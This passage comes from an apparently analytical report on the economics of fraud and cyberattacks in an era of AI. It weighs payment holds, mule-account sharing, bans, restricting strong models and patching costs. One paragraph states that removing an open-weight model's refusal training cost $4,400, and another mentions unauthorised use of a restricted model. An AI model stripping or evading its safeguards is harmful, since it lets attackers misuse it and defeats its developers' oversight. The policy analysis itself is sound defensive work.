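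Banks responded partly by holding suspicious payments, which gives victims time to realize what is happening. After the rule took effect, £116 of every £1 million that people sent through the UK's main instant payment system went to these frauds. A bank that held payments at random would therefore delay about £8,600 of honest money for every £1 of fraud. If its software could pick out payments 100 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average payment, it would delay about £86. Frontier Economics found that the extra checks fell mainly on cryptocurrency and international payments and on customers who seemed vulnerable, with little sign of wider harm.

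Banks can also share lists of mule accounts. Suppose a gang pays $800 to recruit a mule with accounts at four banks, and each account handles two transfers before the bank closes it. The recruitment cost is $100 per transfer. If the first bank to notice warns the other three, the mule handles only two transfers, and the cost rises to $400 per transfer. AI does little to lower this cost as long as each account needs a real person. But someone listed by mistake could lose access to every bank at once. Frontier Economics did not separate the effect of such controls from that of payment holds and warnings.

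The websites and phone companies that scammers use to find victims do not share the cost of refunds under this rule. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data showing which platforms fraudsters use.

### Keeping the strongest models from attackers

AI developers can try to raise attackers' fixed costs by banning accounts and restricting their best models. Bans alone add little, because each costs the attacker about $3 to $11 at Musser's estimate of half an hour to two hours of work per ban and $5.47 an hour. If a developer bans a phisher after every 1,000 emails, the bans add at most about one cent per email.

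Attackers can also switch to an open-weight model. Removing GLM-5.3's refusal training cost $4,400, the same as 400 bans at $11 each. Someone who runs that model on their own computers leaves no account records for the police to trace. Bans and tracing therefore work best against attackers who need something that open models can't do.

Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders a head start. Cheng and colleagues forecast that models as capable as Mythos Preview will become widely available 7 to 13 months after its announcement.

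The value of such a delay depends on how much defenders repair in the meantime. Suppose that half of the organizations still without a patch install it every 87 days, the median Moody's found, and that attackers can't find the flaw until they get an equally strong model. The table shows the average share of organizations still exposed at that point. The middle column assumes that every flaw gets a patch on the first day. The right column assumes that only 12 percent do, as in Anthropic's November count of open-source flaws.

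| Delay | Exposed if all flaws get a patch | Exposed if 12% of flaws get a patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 49% | 94% |
| 6 months | 24% | 91% |
| 12 months | 5% | 89% |

If 20,000 organizations run a flawed program and attackers later break into one in 100 of those still exposed, at a loss of $40,000 each, the damage without a delay is $8 million. A six-month delay saves about $6.1 million per flaw if every flaw gets a patch, but only about $0.7 million if 12 percent do, because a delay mostly postpones the damage from unpatched flaws.

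Even these figures may be too high, because a patch shows even attackers with weak models where to look. Surnow's *Who Pays?* also mentions reports of people using Mythos without permission, so the delay may be shorter than the developers intend.

Restricted access also leaves out many defenders. Surnow points out that it favors large companies with strong security, while small and foreign firms stay exposed. She adds that prominent security researchers complain that safeguards make public models nearly useless for their work. She suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties scan these firms' networks for them, so that the firms benefit from the model without having access to it. If a scan cost $300 in computing, like the simulated attack described earlier, most small firms could afford one a year, though someone would still have to fix what it found.

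### Lowering defenders' costs

Several measures would let one organization do work that thousands now have to do separately, or give it a reason to.

| Measure | Who pays | Who gains | Legitimate use it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | The software maker | Every user | Organizations whose other programs stop working after an update |
| Secure defaults, such as a required second proof of identity | The software maker and its support staff | Users who would not have changed the settings | People who lose their phone or share an account |
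| Public funding of open-source repair | Taxpayers | Everyone who uses the software, in any country | Almost none, though volunteers have more patches to review |
| Sharing warnings about attacks | The organization that shares | Mostly other organizations | People and businesses that a warning names by mistake |
| Liability for insecure software | Software makers, and their customers through prices | Organizations that use the software | Small developers, and volunteers unless the law exempts them |

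Automatic updates reduce the installation cost, which made up nearly all of the $10.01 million in the earlier example of a patch for 20,000 organizations. But a bad update sent to everyone at once would cost $10 million at the failure rate in that example. A developer who first sends it to 200 organizations can expect about two failures, costing $100,000, and can then stop the rollout and fix the update. The other 19,800 organizations stay exposed a little longer.

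Secure defaults help organizations that would never change a setting themselves, such as the many British businesses without two-factor authentication in the survey that Murphy and Stone cite. Because so many break-ins involve weak account management, a safer login might protect many of these companies more than another patch would.

Public funding would help most where volunteers write the patches. In November, 4,458 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were unpatched. If each took a programmer two full weeks at $62 an hour, the engineer's rate that Heiding and colleagues used, repairing them all would cost about $22 million, less than the $30.5 million prize pool of DARPA's competition. The cost could be lower, because the two weeks may include time when nobody was working on the patch. Funding can't immediately provide programmers who know each program well, and users would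 still have to install the patches.

Holding software makers liable for flaws would give them more reason to pay for prevention. Suppose a maker could spend $100,000 on a more careful review and prevent a flaw that would cost each of its 20,000 customers $500 to patch. The review would save customers $10 million, but the maker would get almost none of that. Surnow notes that courts and regulators usually hold the company that suffered the break-in responsible, and that the legal position of software makers is unclear. SolarWinds, for example, was not held liable for a 2020 attack that spread through its software. Surnow recommends that the US government decide when software makers should pay, and compares them to carmakers who sell unsafe vehicles.

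The British refund rule offers some support for this idea, because receiving banks worked harder against money mules once they had to pay for the fraud. But software makers would be harder to hold responsible, because a break-in often involves a software flaw, a late update and a stolen password, whereas a bank can count its fraudulent payments. Makers who feared lawsuits might also release new products more slowly. It is also unsettled whether AI developers are liable for what others do with their models, and after releasing an open-weight model, a developer cannot withdraw it from people who misuse it.

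An example shows how a company's spending on its own protection can, as Bono argues, simply send the attacker elsewhere.

Suppose an attacker has time for only one attack and gains whatever the victim loses. A break-in would cost company A $1 million and company B $800,000, and an attack on either has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. The attacker chooses A, where the expected gain is $100,000. A then spends $20,000 to cut its risk to 7 percent, which reduces the expected gain to $70,000, so the attacker moves to B, where it is $80,000. B spends $20,000 to cut its risk to 7 percent, and the attacker goes back to A. Together, the companies have spent $40,000 to reduce the expected loss by $30,000.

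If agents let the attacker go after both companies, the same $40,000 of spending is worthwhile because it cuts the total expected loss by $54,000, from $180,000 to $126,000. Bono's argument about wasteful spending therefore applies mainly to attacks that still need scarce human skill.
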